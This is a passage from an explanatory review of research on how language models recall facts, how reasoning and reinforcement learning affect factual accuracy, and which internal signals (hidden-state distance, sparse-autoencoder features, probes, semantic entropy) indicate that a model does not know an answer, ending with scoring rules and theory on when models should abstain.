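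Wang and colleagues used the comparison to train models. For each question, they generated some responses with reasoning and some without, and rewarded each one relative to the whole group. A response with reasoning therefore gets less reward when the model does just as well by answering directly. They report that two Qwen3 models were more factually accurate when trained this way than with other methods.

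### Training a model to recall

Reasoning models learn mainly through reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. A model generates several responses to a problem, an automatic check rewards the correct ones, and training makes similar responses more likely. Ma and Hewitt suspected that this leaves models poorly trained to reason about facts. Adding the instruction "think step-by-step" raised GPT-OSS-20B's score by 1.1 percentage points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on Natural Questions, but slightly lowered its score on a mathematics test. The instruction added an average of 0.8 points on the factual questions across four models.

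They then trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA questions, rewarding only the final answer. Its score on new TriviaQA questions rose from 60.1 to 70.0 per cent. It also improved on Natural Questions, from 30.7 to 34.9 per cent, and on HotpotQA, from 25.5 to 27.6 per cent. The rise on SimpleQA, from 3.5 to 4.1 per cent, was not statistically significant. These scores allow for some variation in how the model words its answer. When an exact match was required, the TriviaQA score rose by 27 points, but much of that increase came from learning the expected format.

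The trained model's traces were only slightly longer than the original model's, averaging 107 tokens rather than 94, and they didn't look better reasoned. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model reasoned its way to an author called Abdul Hamid, while the trained model's whole trace was "Answer: Rudyard Kipling." Ma and Hewitt note that after training, the right answer often appeared earlier in the trace, without deeper reasoning before it.

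If the traces hardly improve, training might work without them. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models to give a short answer with no reasoning text. They removed test questions that asked about the same facts as the training questions, so the models couldn't do better by memorising the training answers. The table shows accuracy before and after training.

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
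|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5% → 69.9% | 54.9% → 65.9% | 49.4% → 59.9% |
| Natural Questions | 30.2% → 46.4% | 22.8% → 36.9% | 21.4% → 34.1% |
| PopQA | 23.5% → 31.4% | 21.1% → 27.5% | 17.0% → 22.3% |
| SimpleQA | 5.4% → 4.7% | 3.6% → 4.3% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

The average relative gain was about 27 per cent. The gain was largest on Natural Questions. Performance on SimpleQA didn't improve consistently, because the models gave so few correct answers that training had little to reward. Taking the most common of 32 answers from the untrained model helped only marginally, since this method can't select a correct answer that the model gives less often than a wrong one.

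Part of the measured gain may come from clearer answers. Yang and colleagues used another language model to mark the answers and compared its marks with human ones on 200 responses. Every disagreement was an answer that the humans accepted and the model rejected. Disagreements fell from 11 per cent before training to 5 per cent after, so better phrasing could have added about six percentage points in that small sample.

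The rest seems to come from facts the models could already produce occasionally. On Natural Questions, a trained model did as well with one or two attempts as the original did with 16 or 32. By 256 attempts the gap had mostly closed, so training had made rare correct answers more common. By contrast, the gap between answering with and without reasoning often kept widening up to 100 attempts, so reasoning seems to have reached some correct answers that direct answering almost never produced. The two studies used different models and questions, though, and nobody has compared the methods beyond 100 attempts on the same test.

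The hardest training questions were the most useful. Yang and colleagues selected the questions that a model had failed to answer correctly in any of 128 attempts, which made up about 18 per cent of the training data. Training on these alone produced 83 per cent of the gain from training on all the data, on average, compared with 31 per cent for the same number of easy questions. Correct answers to the hard questions occasionally appeared during training, and the rewards then made them more frequent.

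Training on hard questions can reinforce false statements when the rewarded response includes a reasoning trace. In reinforcement learning that compares responses within a group, a response's effect on training depends on how many standard deviations its reward is above the group's average. If only one response in a group of eight is correct, its reward is 2.65 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.38 for each correct response when seven are correct. A lone correct answer to a hard question therefore has a much larger effect, and training reinforces everything in its trace, including any false statements.

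In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) tested whether models learn these false statements. They trained six Qwen and OLMo models on questions from TriviaQA and from a set of reading-comprehension texts. Between a quarter and just over half of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false statement. The researchers turned false statements from rewarded reasoning traces into multiple-choice questions and gave them to the models at several points during training. After a model had been rewarded for a trace, it chose the false statement from that trace 4.83 percentage points more often on average. For false statements from questions outside the training set, the increase was 0.17 points.

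The effect was generally strongest for the hardest questions. Models also learned false statements almost as strongly when they had withdrawn them later in the same trace. When "None of the above" was the correct option, models chose it 7.23 points less often after training. Choosing a false fact from a list isn't the same as volunteering it in an answer, but the models also gave the false statements a higher probability when asked the question without options. AbstentionBench, a separate benchmark, also found that training for reasoning can make models abstain less often.

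### More thinking or any thinking

One study, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), appears to contradict the rest. Zhao, Hooi and Ng tested 14 reasoning models on 800 questions from SimpleQA and 824 from FRAMES, whose questions often need several facts. They increased the amount of reasoning in stages, using each model's own settings or adding the word "Wait" when a model was about to stop. They told most of the models to answer only if sure.

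For most models, longer reasoning brought no consistent improvement in accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens with almost no change in its score. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro improved on SimpleQA by over six and eight points respectively when their reasoning limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. But the lower limit had often cut their reasoning off before it finished, and doubling the limit to 2,048 brought no further gain.

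Longer reasoning had more effect on whether models answered at all. GPT-OSS-20B's rate of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by 25 percentage points from low to high effort, and 95 per cent of the new wrong answers were to questions it had declined at low effort. Grok-3 mini instead gave fewer wrong answers at high effort. In 93 per cent of the cases where it avoided an error it had made at low effort, it declined to answer.

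One question was when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of the AAAI, an artificial intelligence society. At low reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-20B went through a few years and then abstained. At high effort, its trace went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", citing a list of fellows it couldn't access. The answer was wrong. This resembles factual priming, except that the model invented the supporting details.

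These results are easier to reconcile with *Thinking to Recall* if we separate two comparisons. In that paper, Gekhman and colleagues compared answers given with and without a reasoning trace. Zhao and colleagues mainly compared shorter traces with longer ones, but they also switched reasoning off in six models. Four of the six were more accurate on SimpleQA with reasoning on. The table shows four of the six models, and its last column is calculated from the other two columns.

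| Model | Reasoning | Correct | Wrong | Share of attempts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Off | 20.1% | 24.5% | 45% |
| GPT-5 | On | 41.4% | 14.9% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 12.6% | 29.1% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | On | 22.4% | 48.1% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Off | 23.0% | 37.5% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | On | 25.9% | 46.3% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 3.8% | 77.1% | 5% |
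| Qwen3-8B | On | 3.3% | 30.0% | 10% |

For GPT-5, "off" means its minimal setting, at which it used an average of zero reasoning tokens. Switching reasoning on doubled its score and used an average of 477 tokens per question. Correct answers rose by 21 points while attempts rose by only 12, so a greater willingness to answer is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Both scores come from the same weights, so we can't use a SimpleQA score to judge how much a model has stored unless we know how it was allowed to answer.

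The result for Gemini 2.5 Flash is harder to interpret. It got many more questions right with reasoning on, but it also attempted 71 per cent of the questions instead of 42 per cent, and the share of attempts it got right barely changed. Qwen3-8B got no more questions right with reasoning on. It mainly abstained more often, which cut its wrong answers by more than half.

The studies also score answers differently. Zhao and colleagues mark one answer per question and count refusals separately from errors, while Gekhman and colleagues use pass@k, which counts a refusal as a failure. Some of the gain they found from reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Flash could therefore come from fewer refusals. If that were the main cause, we would expect the gap between reasoning on and off to narrow with more attempts, because a model that declines half the time still answers in about 50 of 100 attempts. Instead,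 the gap often widened. Refusals could still explain the result for questions that the model always declines with reasoning off.

Filler stopped helping beyond a certain length, which also fits the finding that longer reasoning brings diminishing returns. Longer reasoning may be more useful when a question does need steps. *Scaling Reasoning can Improve Factuality in Large Language Models* reports that additional computation and larger token budgets improved accuracy on complex questions by 2 to 8 per cent.

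Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on what any amount of thinking can achieve. Without outside information, everything in a reasoning trace comes from the question and the weights. The final answer therefore can't carry more information about the correct one than the weights already hold. If there are *m* equally likely answers and the weights hold *I* bits of information about which is right, the chance of error is at least

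1 − (*I* + 1) / log₂ *m*

If a question has 1,024 possible answers and the model has stored no information about which is correct, this bound puts the error rate at 90 per cent or more, however long the model reasons. The actual rate would be 99.9 per cent, because the model could only guess.

The limit applies to facts that a model never learned and can't infer from others. Reasoning could still help when the weights hold the answer but a direct question fails to retrieve it, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. The strongest models had encoded nearly all the facts in WikiProfile, so for well-documented subjects the limit may be far above what models achieve by answering directly. For obscure facts the limit could be close to zero, and more thinking would then only give the model more time to invent support for a guess.

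## Whether a model's internal state shows that it does not know

If a model never learned a fact and can't infer it, more reasoning won't supply it, and the most useful answer is "I don't know". To give that answer at the right times, the model, or software that monitors it, needs some sign that the fact is missing. On the nearest-neighbour account, one such sign would be a hidden state that is far from every stored fact.

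Liang and colleagues tested this idea on their invented entities, where they knew exactly what the model had stored. Other researchers have looked for signs that a model lacks a fact in features that respond to familiar names, in classifiers trained on hidden states, and in disagreement between repeated answers.

### Distance to the nearest stored fact

For each of the 1,600 entities, Liang and colleagues asked the trained model for the code in several standard wordings. They recorded the last-layer hidden state just before the first digit of the answer, then averaged these vectors to get a centre for that fact. The margin of a new question is the distance from its hidden state h to the nearest centre:

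margin = minᵢ ‖h − mᵢ‖

Here mᵢ is the centre for entity *i*. The researchers compared margin with output entropy, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token. The table shows averages for the model they trained on 53 question templates.

| Type of question | Questions | Correct | Output entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored code, standard wording | 200 | 100% | 0.000 | 22.0 |
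| Stored code, new wording | 50 | 100% | 0.000 | 34.9 |
| Stored code, with a different code in the prompt | 50 | 32% | 0.111 | 102.2 |
| Unknown entity | 100 | 0% | 0.382 | 133.1 |
| Unknown entity, with its code in the prompt | 50 | 0% | 0.486 | 149.8 |

Across all 450 questions, margin distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.993, meaning a randomly chosen wrong answer had a larger margin than a randomly chosen right one 99.3 per cent of the time. Entropy had an AUROC of 0.968.

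Despite these similar scores, entropy could not separate about 13 per cent of the answers about unknown entities from correct answers, because both had almost no entropy. An entropy cut-off that caught every answer about an unknown entity would also reject 99.5 per cent of the correct answers to questions in the standard wording. A margin cut-off could catch them all without rejecting any of those correct answers, whose margins were all below 32, while the margins for unknown entities were all above 104. Requiring a detector to catch every error exaggerates the difference, since entropy would do much better if it were allowed to miss a few. Still, the hidden state contained information that softmax discarded, as in the two-fact memory whose unstored query got the more confident answer.

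Liang and colleagues describe the training data inconsistently. Their main account mentions no refusals, but an appendix lists 1,000 examples in which the model declines questions about unknown entities. If the tested model was trained on these examples, the training itself could have helped separate unknown entities from known ones.

Margin worked less well when the prompt contradicted a stored code. The nearest centre belonged to the right entity in 96 per cent of these cases, but the model usually gave a wrong code. It made most of these errors in the later digits, and no measure taken at the first digit had an AUROC above 0.75. A nearby centre can therefore show that the model has stored a fact, but not that the model will state it correctly.

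### More confident errors in larger models

Liang and colleagues also argue that output entropy becomes less useful as models grow. They gave 12 instruction-tuned models 1,500 questions each from TriviaQA and from NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions. They counted a wrong answer as confident if its output entropy was below 0.1. The table shows the results for seven of the models.

| Model | Correct on TriviaQA | Confident share of errors, TriviaQA | Confident share of errors, NQ-Open |
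|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 17.7% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.2% | 5.5% | 11.8% |
| Falcon3-7B | 54.5% | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0% | 7.1% | 13.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 69.9% | 20.2% | 11.9% |
| Falcon3-10B | 61.6% | 6.4% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.0% | 21.2% | 27.1% |

Larger models made fewer errors, but a larger share of their errors were confident. Qwen2.5-14B gave a confident wrong answer to about 18 per cent of all NQ-Open questions, compared with about 0.1 per cent for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The confident share of errors also varied between models of about the same size. On TriviaQA, it was eight times as high for Mistral-7B as for Falcon3-7B.

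The researchers explain the rise by looking at how far the highest logit is ahead of the second highest. Output entropy falls below 0.1 when this lead exceeds about 5. If the leads on wrong answers follow an exponential distribution with mean Δ, the share of wrong answers that are confident is

C = exp(−c/Δ)

where c is the cut-off of about 5. On TriviaQA, the mean lead was 0.86 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 3.01 for Qwen2.5-14B. The formula then gives 0.3 and 19 per cent, close to the measured 0.3 and 21.2 per cent.

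As the share of confident errors grows, a fixed entropy cut-off will miss a larger share of the errors that remain. Entropy isn't necessarily a worse guide, though, because the model's confidence in right answers may rise even faster.

The evidence that margin improves with size is much weaker. It comes from small artificial networks that memorised 500 pairs of entities and codes. Widening the network from 16 to 256 units raised the average margin of unknown entities from 1.2 to 153 times that of known ones, but accuracy on the memorised pairs fell from 90 to 55 per cent. Larger language models generally recall more facts than smaller ones, so these networks are a poor stand-in for them.

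### Why the perfect score on real facts is misleading

Invented codes are an unusual kind of knowledge, so Liang and colleagues also tested the original Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 196 real facts about national capitals, official languages and continents. The model answered 149 correctly. Margin separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly (AUROC 1.000), while entropy had an AUROC of only 0.622.

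The method almost guarantees this result. The researchers built centres only for the 149 questions that the model had answered correctly, by averaging the hidden states for three wordings of each. Every correctly answered question therefore had its own centre nearby, and the 47 wrongly answered questions had none. If the researchers had built centres for those 47, their margins would probably have been small too, because rewordings of a question tend to produce similar hidden states whether or not the model knows the answer. Anyone using the method would also have to know which answers were right before building the centres.

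A fairer test uses centres from one set of questions to judge answers to another. Liang and colleagues did this with centres built only from capitals:

| Test questions | AUROC of margin |
|---|---|
| Official languages | 0.171 |
| Continents | 0.528 |
| TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions | 0.476 |

Two of these scores are close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The score for languages is far below it, so the questions the model got right were usually farther from the capital centres than the ones it got wrong. When the researchers pooled languages and continents, the AUROC rose to 0.849, higher than for either relation alone. This is most likely because distances differed between the two relations and the model was more accurate on one of them, so the pooled score is poor evidence that distance shows when the model does not know an answer.

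Liang and colleagues had more success with a small network trained on capitals to estimate margin directly from the hidden state. It scored 1.000 on languages and 0.620 on continents, and they suggest that it had learned a general sign of being near a stored fact. But entropy scored 1.000 on languages and 0.512 on continents, so the network did better only on continents, and not by much.

On TruthfulQA, margin scored 0.858 with centres built from the model's own correct answers to that test. The model answered only 59 of the 817 questions correctly, and those 59 again had an advantage because the centres were built from them. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover misconceptions that a model has learned well, since the model's hidden state may then be close to a well-formed but false entry.

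### Recall without a distance signal

Even for invented codes, margin depends on how the model learned them. Liang and colleagues trained other versions of the model on a single question template and measured how well margin distinguished known from unknown entities. The table shows the AUROC for two placements of the add-on weights.

| Stored entities | MLP layers only | Attention and MLP layers |
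|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| 200 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 400 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| 800 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 1,600 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

By 400 entities, the signal had fallen to about chance. Yet with 1,600 entities, both versions still recalled every code when the question used the training template. A model can therefore retrieve facts perfectly even when the distance to the nearest centre does not show that it has stored them.

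Liang and colleagues attribute the loss to crowding, since more facts have to share the same space. Training on 53 templates seems to have overcome this, because the resulting model had an AUROC of 0.993 with 1,600 entities. Ordinary training text probably states famous facts in many ways and obscure ones in only a few. If so, the distance signal may be weakest for obscure facts, where a warning would be most useful.

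How well margin distinguishes known from unknown entities also depends on the layer. In another version of the model, it was no better than chance in the earliest layers, separated them perfectly at layers 29 and 30 of 36, then fell to an AUROC of 0.73 at the last layer. Because the signal appears so late, it can't guide the search for an answer in earlier layers. The model would need a second pass, which a reasoning trace might provide.

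The researchers also tried adding a small network that predicts whether the model's answer will be correct. Training it together with the add-on weights disturbed the arrangement of the stored facts. The margin's AUROC fell from 0.994 to 0.728, and the network did worse than one trained afterwards on fixed hidden states.

### Where the wrong codes came from

If the model retrieved codes by nearest-neighbour lookup, a question about an unknown entity should return the code of the closest stored entity. Liang and colleagues found that the model's invented codes matched stored ones 17 to 21 times as often as they would by chance, but only about 16 per cent of the matching codes belonged to the nearest entity.

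They attribute most of the other matches to the output layer, which favoured digit sequences from the training data regardless of the hidden state's position. In one sample, a model gave the code 95991 for both E002003 and E002004. A minority of errors looked more like a failed lookup. For 9 of 100 unknown entities, the hidden state had started to move towards an entity with a similar name. For example, a question about E002050 moved it towards E001050. Even then, it was about 120 from the nearest centre, compared with 22 for a stored code.

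Detecting ignorance by distance and retrieving facts by distance are therefore separate abilities. In this experiment, distance showed that the model hadn't stored a code but usually didn't predict which wrong code the model would give.

Liang and colleagues attribute such errors to the lack of an attractor basin, the region around a stored fact that draws in nearby hidden states. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) proposes instead that false answers have their own wide basin. In tests at one layer, intervening at a single step turned a correct generation false 58 to 67 per cent of the time, but corrected a false one at most 29 per cent of the time. If false answers can be this stable, a settled hidden state does not prove that the model has found a stored fact.

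### Recognising a name

Measuring margin requires a list of stored facts, which nobody has for an ordinary model. A general signal of familiarity would need no list.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for an internal signal that a model does not know something. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Researchers call these directions features, and many respond to a recognisable concept. Ferrando and colleagues asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and unknown if it got all of them wrong.

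In the middle layers, some features responded almost only to known entities and others almost only to unknown ones, across all four entity types. One feature for unknown entities responded to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and Wilson Brown, a made-up player.

These features affect whether a model answers. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B made it decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Removing that feature's direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-entity feature made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss.

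Strengthening the unknown-entity feature also made the attention heads that extract facts pay less attention to the name. But the added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden state they changed, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, so the features may have less influence in normal use.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to decline questions by default. In conversations, features that lead it to decline are active from the start, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, it answers basketball, but it declines to answer for Michael Batkin because the name is unfamiliar. When researchers strengthened the features for known answers, the model named a seemingly random sport for Batkin. A default like this could help explain why models told to admit ignorance almost never answered the questions in SyntHal,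 which were all about invented subjects.

### Knowing the subject but not the fact

A familiarity check can fail when a model recognises the subject but doesn't know the fact. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. Some of the features for known answers were active, apparently because the model recognised his name. When researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

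In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) measured both familiarity and accuracy for each of 126 athletes. A third of them were famous, a third were real but obscure, and a third were invented. Brzezinka asked four Polish Bielik models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, to say in one sentence who each athlete was.

Before each model began its answer, Brzezinka measured how concentrated the activity was in its MLP layers. If neuron *i* has activity aᵢ, its share of the total is pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σaⱼ², and the concentration is Σpᵢ². This is 1 if a single neuron accounts for all the activity and 0.25 if four neurons share it equally.

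The better of this measure and a similar one based on entropy distinguished famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.98 in every model. It distinguished famous athletes from obscure real ones equally well, so the invented names can't explain the whole result. But it also distinguished obscure athletes from invented ones, though less well (0.70 to 0.82), so part of the signal may reflect the names themselves.

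Accuracy was far lower and depended much more on the size of the model. Brzezinka asked each question five times. The smallest model got all five answers fully correct for none of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest for 19. With more lenient marking, the figures were 6 and 33. So even a model that gave few accurate answers about famous athletes had distinct internal activity when it processed their names. Among the famous athletes, the concentration measures did not reliably predict which answers were correct.

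A probe that reads hidden states might do better, because researchers can train it directly on correctness. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trains a probe for each layer on the hidden state at the last prompt token, before the model generates anything. It notes that a successful probe doesn't show that the model itself uses the information. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) summarises earlier work in which such probes predicted success on trivia questions better than chance but were less successful on mathematics.

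For the famous athletes, Brzezinka's best probe reached an AUROC of 0.93, in the largest model. But that model answered unreliably about only nine of them, and results for other models and marking schemes were inconsistent. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in another Gemma model that distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the feature activated on phrases such as "the cause of the fire remains under investigation". Both results suggest that a signal about the particular fact exists but is weaker than the signal about the subject.

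### Errors built on real knowledge

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that probes detect whether a model is using knowledge about the subject, rather than whether its answer is true. In one of the paper's examples, a model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston might say that she was born in Portland. In another, a model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because its training text often mentions the two together. Both answers are false, but the second uses a real association, as a correct answer would.

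To separate these cases, the researchers asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B for people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. They then blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They called an error an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

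The table shows how well different signals distinguished each kind of error from correct answers in LLaMA, measured by AUROC.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the subject's hidden state | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.48 |
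| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement between five answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Every signal detected unassociated errors well but associated errors poorly. The probability of the answer detected associated errors no better than guessing, because the model assigned them about as much probability as correct answers. Results for Mistral were similar.

This pattern is partly a result of how the researchers sorted the errors. They classed an error as associated if it depended strongly on the subject, so attention to the subject was bound to be similar to that for correct answers. The probe on the last token's hidden state is better evidence, because the researchers didn't use that state to sort the errors. The probe's score of 0.69 is above chance, so the state holds some information about whether an answer is true, but a detector this weak would miss many errors or reject many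 correct answers.

These errors are a particular problem for measures based on distance. In LLaMA's later layers, the hidden states for associated errors overlapped almost completely with those for correct answers, scoring 0.002 on a scale of cluster separation from −1 to 1. Unassociated errors scored 0.40 and formed their own cluster, probably because little information about the subject had reached the last token and the hidden states mostly reflected the questions' shared wording. Cheang and colleagues didn't measure margin, but a short distance to the hidden states of correct answers would be weak evidence that an answer is correct. Closeness to the cluster of unassociated errors might be a better sign that the model knows nothing about the subject.

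Liang and colleagues couldn't have observed associated errors with their unknown entities, because the model had learned nothing about those entities. In ordinary use such errors may be common. For people whose Wikipedia pages are viewed least, 94 per cent of LLaMA's answers were unassociated errors and 1 per cent were associated errors. For people whose pages are viewed most, 34 per cent were unassociated errors and 14 per cent were associated errors, so associated errors made up about three in ten of all errors. A detector tested mainly on obscure or invented people will therefore look better than it would on questions about famous people.

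### Agreement between answers

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Comparing the words alone would overstate disagreement, because "1838" and "He was born in 1838" mean the same thing. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are. If a share pᵢ of the answers falls into group *i*, the semantic entropy is

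−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Five answers that all give 1838 have a semantic entropy of 0 (using natural logarithms). If three give 1838 and the other two give two different years, the entropy is 0.95. If all five differ, it is 1.61, the maximum for five answers.

Brzezinka measured semantic entropy, which is how much a model's answers vary in meaning, by using another language model to group five answers about each athlete. Semantic entropy distinguished famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.83. The concentration of MLP activity had a higher AUROC and required only one pass through the prompt instead of five answers. One reason semantic entropy did worse is that models can give consistent answers about people who don't exist. In the largest model, average semantic entropy was lower for invented athletes (0.97) than for obscure real ones (1.29).

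Semantic entropy was better at predicting correctness, with an AUROC of up to 0.87. But this test included obscure and invented athletes, about whom the models were almost bound to be wrong. The test of MLP activity against correctness used only famous athletes, so the two results aren't directly comparable. In the study by Cheang and colleagues, agreement between answers had an AUROC of only 0.62 for associated errors, although this method can, in principle, detect a confident answer that changes from one attempt to the next.

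Checking whether a model's answers agree can't catch an error that the model repeats every time. It would also miss the errors that Kim and colleagues called confabulations, where the model stayed confidently wrong however they reworded the question.

### From signal to refusal

An internal signal prevents false answers only if the model, or software around it, acts on it. The Bielik models almost never acted on such a signal. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of whom were obscure or invented, Brzezinka found two refusals and one hedged answer. *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, a forum post about Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, similarly reports that the model represents whether a question has an answer separately from its tendency to abstain.

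Training can connect the signal to a refusal, but it can't compensate for too weak a signal. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to decline 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors, while keeping its original answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. On new questions, it declined 82 per cent of those that had led to unassociated errors but only 28 per cent of those that had led to associated ones, about the same as the 29.5 per cent it declined of questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it still declined only 33 per cent of new questions of that kind.

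## When a model should answer and when it should abstain

Even a model that could calculate its exact chance of being right would need a rule for when to answer, and that rule should depend on how much harm a wrong answer would do. If the model has a 60 per cent chance of being right about Bizet's birth year, it should guess in a pub quiz but abstain when someone is about to carve the year on a monument.

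### A threshold for answering

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, express this trade-off as a scoring rule. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

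When t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. The paper prints 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3. An answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 80 per cent the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so it should answer. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9.

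Kalai and colleagues want test designers to state the threshold in the instructions for each question. One model can then score best at every threshold by abstaining more often as the penalty for mistakes rises. If the threshold is not stated, a mild penalty will favour models that answer more often, and a harsh one will favour models that abstain more often.

### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that models keep guessing like this partly because of how developers grade them.

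Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention, which amounts to a confidence threshold of zero for answering. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the other 40, while the second guesses and gets 4 of them right. The first scores 60 and the second 64. If each wrong answer lost 3 points, the first would still score 60, but the second would score −44.

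Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks. Nine used right-or-wrong grading, and only WildBench gave any credit for "I don't know". Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will train them to guess. Kalai and colleagues doubt that a few extra hallucination tests can outweigh this pressure, so they want mainstream tests to penalise mistakes.

A training experiment also supports their case, which otherwise rests on theory and this survey. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier study of three models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers trained some copies with a right-or-wrong reward and others with a reward that penalised mistakes, then tested all of them on new questions with a penalty for mistakes. The copies trained with right-or-wrong rewards did worse in all six comparisons.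 On TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B averaged −0.13 per question after right-or-wrong training and +0.03 after training with penalties. Declining every question would score 0. The size of the difference shows how much the reward matters, although we would expect a model to do better on a test that resembles its training.

A penalty gives a model a reason to abstain but, as Terven and colleagues point out, no information about how likely its answer is to be right. They gave the original Qwen3-14B a stated threshold of 0.65 or 0.85 and allowed it to decline. It still answered 79 per cent of TriviaQA questions, and 43 per cent of those answers were wrong. For this model, stating the threshold wasn't enough without further training.

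### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues also explain why models produce false statements before anyone grades their answers. Their argument is about base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants.

They start from an easier task, recognising whether a statement is true. Imagine a list in which half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods. We can use a base model to sort the list by accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above a fixed cut-off. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate when it writes statements of its own is at least

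2 × (its error rate when sorting) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid responses and E the number of plausible false ones. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates, so V/E is tiny. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model's own statements and statements from the training text pass the cut-off. Ordinary pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions by rescaling its probabilities.

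If someone's birthday is missing from a model's training data, the model can't distinguish the true date from false ones. Its error rate when classifying statements about the birthday as true or false can approach 50 per cent, and the lower bound on its error rate when generating such statements then approaches 100 per cent.

Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing to estimate how many birthdays a model has never seen. The share of examples in a sample that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next example will be new. Suppose 20 per cent of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthday appears only once. If users ask about each person's birthday in proportion to how often the training data mentions it, about 20 per cent of questions will concern birthdays that are not in the data. A base model should therefore get at least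 about 20 per cent of birthday questions wrong.

A model may well learn a fact from one appearance, so this result doesn't mean that it must get such facts wrong. The number of facts that appear only once matters because it indicates how many facts are missing from the training data altogether.

The full theorem also subtracts a term that depends on the number of training examples, N. For birthdays, it says that with at least 99 per cent probability the error rate is no lower than

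s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where *s* is the share of examples that appear once. If *s* is 20 per cent and δ is zero, the bound is about 18 per cent for 100 million examples and 8 per cent for a million. For 100,000 examples it falls below zero and guarantees nothing.

A base model could avoid these errors by writing "I don't know", but it imitates its training text, and people who write about a birthday usually give the date. The bound assumes this imitation, so it doesn't apply to a model that abstains more often than its training text does. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else. Like a nearest-neighbour table with a strict cut-off, it never hallucinates because it answers only when the question matches a stored entry.

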